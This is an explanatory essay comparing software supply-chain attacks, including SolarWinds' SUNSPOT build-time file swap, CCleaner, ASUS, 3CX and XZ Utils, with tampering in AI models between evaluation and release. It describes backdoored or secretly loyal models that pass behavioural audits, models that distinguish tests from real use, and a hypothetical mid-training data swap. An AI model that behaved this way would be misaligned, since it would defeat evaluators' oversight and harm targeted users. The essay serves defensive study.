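# Software supply-chain compromises as precedents for tampering between review and release

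## What review checks and where a release can change afterwards

A software supply-chain compromise is an unauthorized change to a program somewhere between the people who write it and the people who run it. Victims often install the harmful code without being careless, because it is included in a program they get from its usual place, sometimes with a valid signature. In several of the best-documented cases, developers had reviewed the source code (the text that programmers write), but users received an installer or a package built from it, and the attacker made the change in between.

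AI developers have a similar gap. A company evaluates a model, publishes the results, and then serves a model under the same name. Outsiders have little means of knowing whether the two are the same, and if someone at the company altered the model, their colleagues may not know either. An *artifact* is the file or set of files that someone actually ships or runs, such as an installer, a package, or a set of *model weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how an AI model behaves.

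### From source code to a download

A developer working on a small program that shrinks photographs changes thirty lines of its source code and submits them to the repository, the server that keeps the code and its history. A colleague reads those lines and approves them. An automated process, the *build*, then fetches the source together with libraries written by other people, compiles everything into machine instructions and packs the result into an installer. The *build platform* consists of the machines and services that run builds, together with their administrators. Someone signs the installer and uploads it to a download server or a package registry, other servers copy it, and a user downloads and runs it.

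The colleague reviewed thirty lines of text, but the user gets a large file of machine code that hardly anyone will ever read. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting the software supply chain, starts from the observation that an insider or someone using a stolen account can change code after every scan and review is over. It gives a known case of compromise for each link in the chain.

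An attacker broke into the PHP language project's own code server and inserted two malicious changes into the repository, where they were at least visible as source. At the start of the build, an attacker published versions of the Great Suspender, a browser extension, that did not come from their stated source code. The SolarWinds attackers altered the program during the build itself, so the repository looked clean. Even an archive of plain source code is a step removed from what reviewers read. SLSA classes a ZIP file of source as a package because some process had to produce it, and the XZ Utils backdoor was complete only in a release archive. At the distribution stage, a researcher ran mirrors (copies) of several popular package registries and could have served malicious packages from them.

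Some of these steps change the artifact and others only move it, and defenders need different tools for the two kinds. Compiling necessarily produces different bytes from the ones the reviewer read, while uploading, mirroring and downloading should leave every byte unchanged.

### Hashes, signatures, provenance and rebuilding

A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a file. In practice, any change to the file changes the hash, and even nearly identical files have hashes with no visible resemblance. Under SHA-256, a common method, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

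Suppose a tester examines the photograph program's installer on Monday and records its hash, and on Friday a user downloads the installer and computes a different one. The user now knows that the file is not the one the tester examined, but not whether it is harmful. A developer may have corrected a spelling mistake, the build may have run again and put a new date in the file, or someone may have added a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions its author chose). If the hashes had matched, the user would have had the file that was tested, including any problems the tester missed. The comparison also depends on where the user found Monday's hash, because an attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash printed beside it.

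Comparing hashes is a good way to detect whether a file changed when it was moved. It can't confirm that an installer was built from the reviewed source, because the source and the installer have different hashes even when nobody has tampered with the build.

A *signature* is cryptographic proof that the holder of a particular key approved an exact sequence of bytes. Changing the bytes after signing invalidates the signature, but if they were changed before signing, the signature covers the altered version and the check on the user's computer passes.

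*Provenance* is a signed record of which platform produced an artifact, from which source and with which settings. It is one kind of *attestation*, a signed statement about an artifact. A user, or more likely the user's software, can check that the record names the project's real repository and usual build platform. This check covers the build step, but it requires trusting the platform, since anyone who fully controls the platform can issue a clean record for a tampered-with build.

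A *reproducible build* gives bit-for-bit the same artifact when independent parties repeat it. If three organizations build the same source on their own machines and all get the published installer's hash, an attacker can't have altered the installer by tampering with only one of the platforms. Rebuilding doesn't detect malicious source, though, so the user still depends on somebody having properly read the thirty lines that the colleague approved.

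### From training data to a server

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) traces the corresponding chain for AI. Engineers collect data, clean it and remove duplicates. Training code processes the data on clusters of specialized chips, adjusting the model's weights and periodically saving copies of them, called *checkpoints*. Further training on smaller, chosen datasets turns the raw model into an assistant. Evaluators then run benchmarks, hostile prompts and other tests on a candidate checkpoint, and the developer uses the results to decide whether to release it. After that decision, the weights are converted into the format the serving software needs, often with *quantization* (storing them at lower numerical precision to save memory), and loaded onto servers, where they run alongside prompts, filters and routing rules.

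The system that is evaluated can differ from the one people use, even if nobody tampers with it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 describes several such differences. Anthropic evaluated multiple snapshots during training, and the card's results come from the final one unless otherwise noted. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a pre-release checkpoint without the external safety classifiers that accompany the released model. When those classifiers fire, they can end the conversation or hand the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic repeated its behavioural audit with this fallback switched on and got slightly worse scores on several measures because the older model was answering some of the questions, though it judged the whole system safer. The results published under one model name therefore describe a pre-release checkpoint,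 a final snapshot, and a system that sometimes replies with a different model. Conversely, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released under two names with different safeguards.

After evaluation, someone can replace a model's weights as they could any other file. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on backdoors in AI systems, calls this a model swap attack, in which an adversary trains a poisoned model separately and substitutes it for the legitimate one. The report recommends the usual software remedy of signing checkpoints and comparing their hashes at each stage. This seems likely to work as well for weights as for an installer, as long as the weights are supposed to stay the same.

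Quantization changes a model's weights by design, so the quantized file has a new hash, usually under the old name. Cesarano and Monperrus note that quantization can measurably reduce accuracy on tasks that need precise numerical reasoning. *Broken on Arrival* (2026), a study of defective quantized models in public registries, cites research in which quantization itself triggers malicious behaviour. In that case, an evaluator who tested the full-precision weights would have tested the wrong artifact. Conversion and quantization can be deterministic, which lets a second party repeat them and compare hashes. But two runs of the same training procedure give different weights, so a checkpoint's hash identifies the file but can't be used to verify how it was produced.

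The last place a release can change is on the server, even if the weights stay the same. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, count the system prompts, retrieval components, misuse classifiers, inference settings, serving software and hardware as parts of what a user reaches through a model's name. Providers update these on their own schedules. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o noticeably flattering, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, and researchers who had evaluated it days earlier could not know whether their findings still held.

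OpenAI attaches an identifier to its responses that is meant to mark the configuration behind them. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of this identifier across six model names over two months. They found none of the names stable enough to pin an evaluation to, including the dated versions that customers choose for their stability. When the identifier changes, a customer cannot tell from it whether the weights or something else changed.

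When other companies host openly published weights, users also can't be sure that the hosts are running those weights. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that a hosted service gives a model name without cryptographic proof, and may be running an older checkpoint or a cheaper substitute. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) summarizes an audit by Gao and colleagues, which found that a third of the tested endpoints for Meta's Llama models deviated from the reference weights. The audit's figure doesn't distinguish cost-cutting from malicious changes, though cost-cutting probably explains most of the deviations.

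### Who makes the change

An outsider with stolen access can do whatever the stolen account can do. The attacker at PHP was an outsider. An *insider* uses legitimate access to make an unauthorized change, as a contractor did at SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, by adding code that redirected funds to the contractor. Most technical controls can't distinguish the two, because the log entries are the same. *Two-person review*, which requires a second authorized person to approve every change before it takes effect, therefore helps against both, unless the outsider steals a second account or the insider finds an accomplice.

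A change ordered by an organization's own leadership is a different problem, because the organization runs the controls. SLSA calls this issue producer trust and leaves it out of scope. Its example is SpySheriff, a supposed anti-spyware product that was itself malicious. The specification offers no solution for closed-source software of this kind. It claims only to reduce insider risk within an organization that the user already trusts.

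Near the top of a company, it is harder to distinguish an insider's actions from the organization's. Banerjee and Aarne observe that senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal review. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, names company leadership and state actors as the main concerns, for much the same reasons. Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely, and note that junior engineers have hands-on access to training that attracts less notice than an executive's actions would. These are judgements rather than counts of cases. The nation-state and insider categories also overlap, because an intelligence service may recruit an employee.

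A workable test is whether the change was approved through the company's own procedure. An executive who has one engineer secretly add data to a training run is still evading the company's rules, and a colleague might notice it or find it in a log. If everyone with approval rights signs off, the records will be in order, and only someone outside the company could find anything wrong. The company still has an advantage over outside testers if it can predict their questions. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a provider that alters its system and tunes the new version to answer the expected test questions as the old one did.

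### Reading code and testing behaviour

A reviewer can read source code, work out what it will do, and point to a suspicious line, though reviewers miss things, sometimes serious ones. Cesarano and Monperrus contrast such "symbolic" artifacts with "trained" ones, whose behaviour nobody can infer by inspecting them. A file of weights is a very long list of numbers, with no comments or functions for a reviewer to follow. Researchers do look inside models, and Anthropic's card for Opus 5 includes some analysis of that kind, but most of the evidence behind a release comes from giving the model inputs and watching what it does.

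Some tampering shows up readily in such tests. If an attacker makes a model generally worse or gives it a blatant political slant, benchmarks and repeated questioning should expose it. But a backdoor that waits for a particular phrase or setting can stay dormant through the whole evaluation. A tampered model could in principle also pursue someone's hidden aims while passing every test, which tampered software does not do. Malicious code carries out its author's instructions, whereas a model could work out for itself what would serve the attacker in situations the attacker never foresaw. For example, it might write slightly weaker code for one government's contractors and sound code for everyone else. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* uses the term *secret loyalty* for a model that someone has intentionally caused to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing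 it. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that present models are capable enough for the most autonomous version. Kwon and colleagues (2026) report in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that proofs of concept in open-weight models already evade audits that rely on behaviour alone.

Such a model would need to tell a test from real use, and current models are good at this when asked. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, which Anthropic reproduces, Opus 5 distinguished real deployment data from synthetic copies with 95% accuracy in paired comparisons, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7. Without being asked, Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.8% of cases. In its unprompted evaluations, the Institute found no sign that Opus 5 was sabotaging safety research, but said it could not be confident that good results there represented behaviour in deployment.

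For software, a hash or a provenance record can link the file that users run to the source code that reviewers checked. For a model, the same tools can show that the weights on the server are the ones evaluators tested, which would rule out a swap after testing. They can't detect an earlier change to the training data, because every later hash and signature would still be valid. Inspecting the data seems unlikely to solve this, since a backdoor can require very few documents. In an experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite, Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to plant one in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

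## SolarWinds: source code replaced during the build

SolarWinds makes Orion, software that IT departments use to monitor the machines on their networks. In 2020 the company sent customers Orion updates containing a backdoor that never appeared in its source code repository. Attackers had installed malware on a build server. When the server compiled Orion, the malware replaced one source file with an altered copy, then restored the original afterwards. Investigators call this malware SUNSPOT and the backdoor it planted SUNBURST.

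### From first access to discovery

SolarWinds could not determine exactly when or how the attackers got in. The timeline in its January 2021 report, *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, begins with suspicious activity in September 2019. In *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, published four months later, the company said the attackers had stolen credentials and studied its development systems and email for at least nine months before October 2019. The company thought the most likely ways in were an unknown flaw in another firm's product, password guessing, or phishing.

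In October 2019 the attackers tested their method. The security company ReversingLabs found that an Orion file from that month contains an empty class (a named container for code) called OrionImprovementBusinessLayer. Adding it let the attackers confirm that SolarWinds' systems would compile, sign and deliver whatever they inserted. Krebs on Security (2021) reported that SolarWinds shipped the update containing this file to customers.

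SUNSPOT's build timestamp is 20 February 2020. SolarWinds says the attackers began inserting the real backdoor, SUNBURST, that same day, though the earliest backdoored file listed by ReversingLabs has a compile time of 24 March. SolarWinds signed and published several affected updates that spring. In June the attackers removed SUNBURST from the company's systems before anyone there had noticed it.

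Two customers had meanwhile reported problems that SolarWinds later thought might be related. SolarWinds investigated the first report with the customer and two outside security firms, but they did not find the cause. The second report came in November, with the same result.

One of the victims, the security company FireEye, found the backdoor. It detected an intrusion into its own network in November 2020, according to *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* by GAO, the US Congress's auditor. SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December. FireEye published *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) the next day, fourteen months after the trial run and almost nine months after the first known backdoored build. MITRE's *SUNSPOT* (2021), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques,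 attributes the implant to APT29, a hacking group widely linked to Russian intelligence.

SolarWinds notified about 33,000 Orion customers. *SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted* (Paganini, 2020) quotes a regulatory filing in which the company said that fewer than 18,000 might have installed an affected version. The press often reported this as the number of organizations hacked. The company later explained that the figure came from download records, and estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST. It based that estimate on a sample of domain lookup records, but says it is consistent with estimates from the US government and other researchers. The hacked customers included nine federal agencies, according to GAO findings reported in Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity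 incidents*.

The two numbers differ partly because some customers never installed the update and others ran it on servers without internet access. The attackers also chose which victims to pursue. SUNBURST first looked up an internet address that contained an encoded form of the victim's network name. The attackers could then decide how to respond, and some responses permanently disabled the backdoor. Everyone who downloaded a given update got the same signed file, and on most networks it probably did nothing noticeable.

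### How SUNSPOT swapped the file

The security firm CrowdStrike helped SolarWinds investigate, and its report *SUNSPOT* reconstructs how the implant of the same name worked. The implant started whenever the build server did, under a file name resembling that of a Windows component. Once a second, it checked the running programs for MsBuild.exe, Microsoft's build tool. When it found the tool, it read the tool's memory to identify the project being built, and continued only if the project was Orion.

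It then targeted a single source file, InventoryManager.cs, which contains a function that Orion runs regularly in the background. SUNSPOT compared the hash of the copy on the server with the hash of the version that the attackers had prepared for. If a developer had since edited the file, the hashes would differ and SUNSPOT would not replace it. Putting an outdated file among newer code could have broken the build, which would have led an engineer to investigate. SUNSPOT stored its own replacement file in encrypted form and also checked that file's hash to confirm that it had decrypted correctly.

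If both hashes were correct, SUNSPOT saved the original under another name and moved the replacement into its place. It had to do this after the build tool started and before the compiler read the file, which explains why it checked every second. The compiler then built the replacement into Orion. An unfamiliar compiler warning in the build log might have made a developer curious, so the attackers surrounded their additions with instructions that turned warnings off and then on again. When the build tool exited, SUNSPOT restored the original file and deleted the backup.

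The attackers also built in a stop signal that let SUNSPOT finish its current swap before quitting, because killing it halfway through could have left the source folder in an inconsistent state and caused errors. CrowdStrike concluded that the attackers had put a lot of effort into hiding from the developers.

### Why the review, the logs and the signature looked normal

SolarWinds found that the attackers had not modified its repository, so a reviewer who read every line of Orion's source code there would have found nothing wrong. Comparing the build server's source folder with the repository between builds would not have revealed the tampering either, because SUNSPOT had already restored the original code. The log showed a successful build with no unusual warnings.

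The signature was valid because SolarWinds' own systems applied it after compiling. ReversingLabs noticed that the file was signed within a minute of being compiled. It concluded that this left too little time for anyone to replace the finished file, and that the regular build system had compiled altered source code. It could not tell whether the attackers had altered the repository or only the copy on the build machine, because a compiled file does not show which. Investigators needed access to the build server to find out.

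Testing the finished product would not have helped much, because SolarWinds's own testers would have seen Orion working as usual. Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate, the compromised DLL file that started a sophisticated cyberattack* (2020) describes a backdoor of almost 4,000 lines that ran a long series of checks before doing anything else. It waited until its file was at least 12 to 14 days old. It stopped if it found certain security tools, or if the network's name suggested a test network or contained "solarwinds".

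### Checks that would have caught the swap

If SolarWinds had built Orion a second time, on a separate machine and from source fetched directly from the repository, the second copy would not have contained the backdoor, and comparing the two would have revealed a difference. In comments to NIST, the US standards agency, the Linux Foundation cited the SolarWinds attack as one that reproducible builds can identify, and warned against assuming that attacks on a hardened build system can never succeed. A second build would probably have caught the October 2019 trial too, since even an empty class changes the compiled file. That would have given SolarWinds more than five months' warning before the first known backdoored build.

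Comparing builds from two machines reveals tampering only if the second machine is clean, and attackers who had spent months in the company's systems might have infected it as well. Untampered builds also have to match, because engineers who see a mismatch after every build, even one caused only by a new date in the file, will soon stop investigating. *It's like flossing your teeth* (2023), a research paper on reproducible builds, says that much of the software industry believes such builds are out of reach for most projects.

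Comparing the source files with the repository takes less work, but a check before or after the build would have passed. SolarWinds would have needed the hash of InventoryManager.cs as the compiler read it. Microsoft's C# compiler can write a hash of each source file into the debugging data it produces alongside a program, and comparing those hashes with the repository would probably have exposed the swap. Attackers with full control of the build machine could forge these hashes too, though SUNSPOT had no such feature.

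A record of file changes might also have exposed SUNSPOT, since source files shouldn't normally change during compilation. FireEye saw the same attackers use a similar technique inside victims' networks: they replaced a legitimate program with their own, ran it, and then restored the original. FireEye advised defenders to search their logs for files deleted and recreated twice within a short time.

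SUNSPOT also relied on a server that kept its disk from one build to the next. If SolarWinds had created a fresh machine for every build and deleted it afterwards, the attackers would have had to break in again each time or alter the template used to create the machines. Cutting the server off from the internet would have made the original break-in harder, but it wouldn't have stopped SUNSPOT once installed, because none of the steps CrowdStrike describes needs a connection.

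ReversingLabs proposed comparing what successive versions of a program can do. Unlike earlier versions, the backdoored Orion file could list other running programs, change user privileges and restart the computer, which are strange additions to a mature product. The company sells software for this analysis and made its argument with hindsight, so it is hard to say whether a busy release team would have acted on the alert. The comparison needs only the finished file, so a customer could run it without seeing the source.

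The second build seems the strongest of these checks because it doesn't require guessing how an attacker will alter the first one. It would have worked equally well if SUNSPOT had tampered with the compiler's output instead of its input.

### SolarWinds' parallel builds

SolarWinds adopted most of these ideas. In May 2021 it said it was building its software in three environments with separate user credentials and comparing the results. SolarWinds' *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* adds that each machine exists only for a single task, and that the system keeps a signed record of every build step in a database that nobody can alter.

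SolarWinds' 2023 document *Secure by Design* explains what each of the three environments does. It was written to show federal customers that the company meets the requirements of Executive Order 14028. A standard environment runs the build, and a validation environment with no internet connection repeats it exactly. The third mainly scans the product for security problems before release. Developers control what they build but not how it is validated, and no single person has access to all three environments.

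SolarWinds argues that an attacker would now have to repeat the attack across several environments that share no privileges. This is persuasive for an attack like SUNSPOT, because the attackers would need a second break-in and both implants would have to make the same change to the same build. If one implant skipped a build because its hash check failed, the two results would differ and set off an alarm. SUNSPOT's designers took great care to avoid even a compiler warning, so they would probably have taken this risk seriously.

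The three environments may give somewhat less protection than three separate builds would. If the third scans the product without recompiling it, an attacker has to corrupt only two builds. Corrupting one build and the system that compares the builds might also be enough.

A more serious weakness is that the builds share their inputs. The instructions for building each product come from project repositories on GitHub, and a malicious change there would reach both builds and produce two identical, compromised results. A poisoned library or compiler used in both environments would have the same effect. SolarWinds requires colleagues to review changes to code and build steps, so protection against this kind of attack depends mostly on how well they review. The validation environment also has to receive its source code and instructions from somewhere inside the company. If they pass through the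 standard environment and nothing checks them against the repository on arrival, an attacker who controls the standard environment could make the validation environment reproduce the tampering.

The process also has a gap at the end. SolarWinds says its tools can strip out timestamps and similar differences for most artifacts, but not for the Microsoft installers that customers receive. For these it records the hash of the installer and reproducible hashes of the components inside. This would catch a replaced component such as the one that contained SUNBURST. An attacker who altered only the installer's own instructions would be harder to catch, because even untampered installers built from the same source differ.

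Dividing access between people reduces the danger from an insider. In the old system, a single administrator of the build server could presumably have done by hand what SUNSPOT did automatically. In the new one, the administrator would need an accomplice in the other environment or a way to get a malicious change past review. Senior managers who can grant access to all three environments could still defeat the arrangement. Customers don't have Orion's source code, so they can't rule this out by rebuilding it themselves and rely on the company's statement that the builds matched.

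### The same swap during a training run

An attacker could use this method on a model. Suppose a developer has reviewed a dataset of ten thousand files, recorded the hash of each one, and started a six-week training job. In the third week, an engineer who administers the storage system replaces a file the job is about to read with a version containing a few hundred extra documents, then restores the original after the job has read the replacement. An auditor who recomputes the hashes after training will find that every file matches. The training script in the repository is the approved one, the logs show ordinary progress, and the developer signs the finished weights.

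The engineer could also swap the training script. A running program has usually loaded its code already, so the swap would usually take effect only after a restart. Long training jobs do restart, for example after a hardware failure, and the altered script would only have to be in place for one restart.

Tampering with training data is in some ways easier than what the SolarWinds attackers did. They had perhaps seconds in each build, while someone tampering with a training run would have weeks. They also had to avoid breaking the build with a mismatched source file, whereas a few hundred strange documents among millions are unlikely to disturb training, and Anthropic's experiment with 250 documents suggests that this could be enough for a backdoor. The developer also can't use the best software check, repeating the build and comparing the results, because a second training run would cost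 as much as the first and produce different weights. Using fresh machines helps little when the data sits on shared storage.

Checking the inputs at the moment of use still works in principle. The program that feeds data to the training job could hash each file as it reads it and send the result to a log that the storage administrators can't edit. Comparing the log with the approved list would reveal that the engineer replaced file 6,200. However, someone who controls the training machines could evade this check by letting the program hash the approved file and then giving the model a different one.

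## CCleaner, ASUS Live Update and 3CX: malicious updates with valid signatures

SolarWinds' own systems signed the backdoored Orion updates after the swap, so the signatures were genuine. Attackers also delivered malicious code with valid signatures to users of CCleaner in 2017, ASUS Live Update in 2018 and the 3CX desktop app in 2023. They obtained the signatures in different ways, which affects what would have stopped them.

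### CCleaner

CCleaner removes temporary files from Windows computers. Its developer, Piriform, released version 5.33 on 15 August 2017, four weeks after the security company Avast bought Piriform. The 32-bit edition contained a backdoor. Cisco Talos (2017), Cisco's threat research group, found it in an installer that was on CCleaner's official download server and had a valid signature in Piriform's name.

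The attackers made the change during the build. According to Avast's *New investigations into the CCleaner incident point to a possible third stage* (2018), they got malware onto Piriform's build server between 11 March and 4 July 2017. Avast also found ShadowPad, a remote-control toolkit, on four Piriform computers, where it had been recording keystrokes since April. Piriform's release process probably applied the signature routinely to whatever the build produced. Cisco Talos thought an outsider had most likely broken into the build environment, but noted that an employee with access could have added the code on purpose. The ShadowPad installations, discovered later, point to an outsider.

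The backdoor went unnoticed for four weeks. According to Avast's *Update to the CCleaner 5.33.6162 Security Incident* (2017), the first warning came on 12 September from another security company, Morphisec. Talos found the backdoor a day later while testing a new detection product with customers. When Talos published its findings, only one of 64 antivirus scanners flagged the program.

About 2.27 million customers downloaded the altered version. It sent the attackers' server a description of each computer, including its installed software and running programs. The server compared the computer's network name with a list of companies and sent a second piece of malware only to chosen machines. Avast at first believed that no customer had received the second piece of malware, based on data from the roughly 30% of CCleaner users who also ran its security software. Cisco Talos then examined files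 from the attackers' server and found 20 machines that had received it, in records covering only four days. Avast's *Additional information regarding the recent CCleaner APT security incident* (2017) used a nearly complete copy of the server's database and raised the number to 40, out of 1,646,536 machines that had contacted the server.

### ASUS Live Update

ASUS installs Live Update on most of its computers to fetch new drivers and firmware. From June to November 2018, the company's official update servers delivered backdoored copies of the updater, according to Kaspersky's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019). More than 57,000 users of Kaspersky's security software installed a backdoored copy. Kaspersky thought the total might exceed a million, while CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019) gives around 500,000 computers. ASUS (2019) reported "a small number of devices", which is hard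 to reconcile with either estimate unless ASUS counted only the attackers' intended targets.

Kaspersky (2019) explains in its full technical report that the attackers took a finished ASUS program, compiled in March 2015, and overwrote parts of it, at first without changing the file's size. They therefore didn't need to touch the source code or the build. The changes broke the program's existing signature, so the attackers signed it again with two genuine ASUS certificates, which link a signing key to the company's name. ASUS had used both certificates for at least 3,000 legitimate files.

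Kaspersky could not establish how the attackers signed the files with ASUS's certificates. It had at first called the certificates stolen, but the full report leaves open whether the attackers copied them or signed the files from a machine inside ASUS that had them installed.

Kaspersky discovered the attack on 29 January 2019, more than seven months after it began. Some users had been suspicious much earlier. In June 2018, one posted a screenshot on Reddit of a "critical update" with no name or version number. Others tried to check the file with a public malware scanner, but they seem to have submitted the legitimate updater, which looked clean. When another user asked about a similar update in September, ASUS's account suggested a virus scan.

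### 3CX and X_TRADER

3CX makes software for phone and video calls and claims more than 600,000 customers. In March 2023 some of them downloaded versions of its desktop app that contained a backdoor. The attack had started with X_TRADER, a different company's program for professional futures traders.

3CX's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise* summarizes the security firm Mandiant's findings. In 2022 a 3CX employee installed X_TRADER on a personal computer. The installer came from the website of its maker, Trading Technologies, and had that company's valid signature, but it contained malware that gave the attackers full control of the computer. Mandiant concluded that they stole the employee's work credentials from it. Two days after infecting the computer, they used those credentials to enter 3CX's network, and they eventually reached both the Windows and macOS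 build environments. Zero Day's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack* reports that these included the servers that compile and sign the company's software. As at Piriform, the attackers could change what went into the build, and the company would sign the result.

It is less clear how the X_TRADER installer came to be signed. Trading Technologies had retired the program in April 2020. The attackers signed a backdoored version with the company's certificate in November 2021, and it stayed on the company's website until August 2022. Trading Technologies told Zero Day that it had switched off everything that ran the old product, which made the signing very hard to investigate.

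The company counted 97 downloads. Google researchers discovered in February 2022 that North Korean hackers had planted malicious code on the same website, but they evidently missed the installer. Nobody seems to have noticed it until Mandiant traced the 3CX break-in back to it and informed Trading Technologies in April 2023, seventeen months after the signing. Trading Technologies objected to the term "supply-chain attack", because it had never supplied 3CX and had told its clients that the program was discontinued. The objection is reasonable as a point about responsibility, but the installer on the employee's computer still had a valid signature from a real company.

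The compromise of 3CX's own app was detected much faster. SiliconANGLE's *3CX breach linked to software supply chain attack on third party* (2023) reports that customers began seeing warnings from their security products around 22 March. Several security firms announced on 29 March that the app was compromised, and 3CX confirmed it the next day, according to Zero Day's *Updates and Timeline for 3CX and X_Trader Hacks*. The attackers had sent further malware to only a small subset of the affected customers, including cryptocurrency firms.

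### What a valid signature proves

To sign a program, a company's system computes the program's hash and combines it with a secret number, the private key, to produce a signature. The company distributes the program with this signature and a certificate in which an outside authority confirms that the matching public key belongs to the company. The user's computer recomputes the hash and uses the public key to check the signature against it.

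A valid signature shows that a file hasn't changed since it was signed and that the signer could use the company's private key. It doesn't show whether anyone at the company requested the signature, whether the company meant to release the file, or whether the file was built from reviewed source code. The signature may also lack a timestamp, as it did in the backdoored ASUS files. Kaspersky suspects the attackers left it out to hide when they had been active.

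A company that discovers misuse of its signing certificate can have the certificate revoked, so that computers stop trusting it. This was difficult for ASUS because thousands of legitimate files depended on the same two certificates. A month after Kaspersky reported the problem, ASUS was still signing new software with one of them. Revocation would have been easier for Trading Technologies, which said it had used the X_TRADER certificate for no other product. That certificate had expired by April 2023, but nobody had revoked it.

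### Keys in hardware and checks before signing

Many companies keep their private keys in a tamper-resistant device that signs on request and never releases the key. An intruder can't copy the key, so they can no longer sign files once the company has shut them out. But the device often receives only a file's hash, which doesn't show where the file came from. If the release process automatically submits every finished build, the device will sign a backdoored one too. Keeping the key in hardware would therefore not have helped SolarWinds, and it probably wouldn't have helped Piriform or 3CX.

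Hardware protection for signing keys made some difference at ASUS. The company's legitimate updater files were signed with a stricter class of certificate that has hardware requirements, and Kaspersky believes the attackers had no access to the device that held it. They used the two ordinary certificates instead, and customers' computers accepted the malicious updates. The better-protected key would have given customers more protection if the updater had rejected files signed with any other key.

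A signing service gives more protection if it checks where a file came from before signing it. It could require a provenance record that matches the file and names the reviewed version of the source. The patched ASUS updater would have failed this check because no ASUS build had produced it. A new X_TRADER installer in 2021 should have failed too, since nobody had reason to authorize builds of a retired product. In both cases, this assumes the attackers had no usable copy of the signing key outside the service.

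A provenance record would probably not have stopped the CCleaner attack, because the attackers controlled the server that would have supplied it. Attackers later published malicious versions of TanStack, a set of web programming libraries, with valid provenance attestations.

To catch a compromised build server, the signing service also needs the hash of a second build made elsewhere, and it has to refuse to sign if the hashes differ. Avast more or less made that second build after the attack, when it released version 5.33.6163, which it described as identical to the affected version but without the backdoor. If Piriform had been able to compare two such builds in August, it would have found the problem before any customer did.

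The second build also needs separate credentials, as SolarWinds later set up. At 3CX, one employee's stolen credentials gave the attackers administrator-level access to the company's systems, and they got into two build environments. They could easily have compromised a third if the same account had access to it.

The people who run the signing service can also defeat these checks. Companies need a way to sign urgent fixes when the normal process is broken, and an engineer who can use it alone can sign a tampered file, as the ASUS attackers did. Two-person review of each emergency signing seems the obvious remedy, and such signings should be rare enough to make this practical.

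A signature on model weights likewise fixes which file the developer approved and contains no information about how that file was made.

### Malware that ignores almost everyone

Only 40 of the 2.27 million machines, about one in 57,000, received the second stage. A tester who watched the altered CCleaner on 1,000 of its users' computers, chosen at random, would have had less than a 2% chance of including one of the 40, and would have needed about 39,000 computers for an even chance. A testing laboratory's chances were worse, because its machines didn't belong to the companies on the list. The first stage ran more widely, but it waited just over ten minutes before doing anything. Cisco Talos thinks this was meant to outlast automated systems that run a suspicious program for a fixed time.

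The malicious file in the ASUS attack contained a list of targets, stored as hashes of their MAC addresses (the identifying addresses of network cards). The backdoor hashed each MAC address it found on a computer and checked the results against the list. If one matched, it contacted the attackers' server for more malware. Otherwise it wrote a small file containing a date one week ahead and did nothing else.

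Kaspersky extracted over 600 target addresses from more than 200 samples. Some entries required two addresses to match. One of those addresses was the same for everyone who used a certain version of VMware, so relying on it alone would have infected machines the attackers weren't targeting. They seem to have cared a good deal about avoiding extra infections, presumably because each one increased the chance of discovery.

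Limiting which infected machines contacted the attackers' server may have delayed discovery. The ASUS backdoor did so only from listed machines and lasted more than seven months, while the CCleaner backdoor did so from over a million and lasted four weeks. Two cases don't establish a pattern, and they differed in other ways, including which security companies happened to be looking.

Kaspersky found the ASUS backdoor without access to a targeted computer. Its researchers noticed suspicious features in the file, analyzed the program and recovered every target's address from its hash, though they couldn't identify most of the owners. Even a complete analysis of the CCleaner program would not have revealed its targets, because the attackers kept that list on their server and changed it over time.

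Evaluators looking for a trigger-based backdoor in a model have the same difficulty as someone testing CCleaner on randomly chosen computers. Kaspersky could find the trigger by reading the program's code, but nobody can yet reliably find one by reading a model's weights.

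## XZ Utils: a backdoor completed only in the release archive

The maintainer of XZ Utils gave the attacker access to the project, whereas the attackers who altered Orion, CCleaner and 3CX's app had to break into a company's systems. XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools, and most Linux systems include its library, liblzma. In February and March 2024, a co-maintainer using the name Jia Tan published two versions, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, with a backdoor that could give its owner control of a server through SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote machine. The harmful code was in the public repository, inside files that weren't human-readable. The script that extracted it was only in the *release archive*, the packed file of source code that a project publishes for others to build from.

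### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin had maintained XZ Utils since 2009, unpaid and mostly alone. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates Tan's first involvement to 29 October 2021, with a patch that added a small file of editor settings. Other harmless patches followed, including one that fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds.

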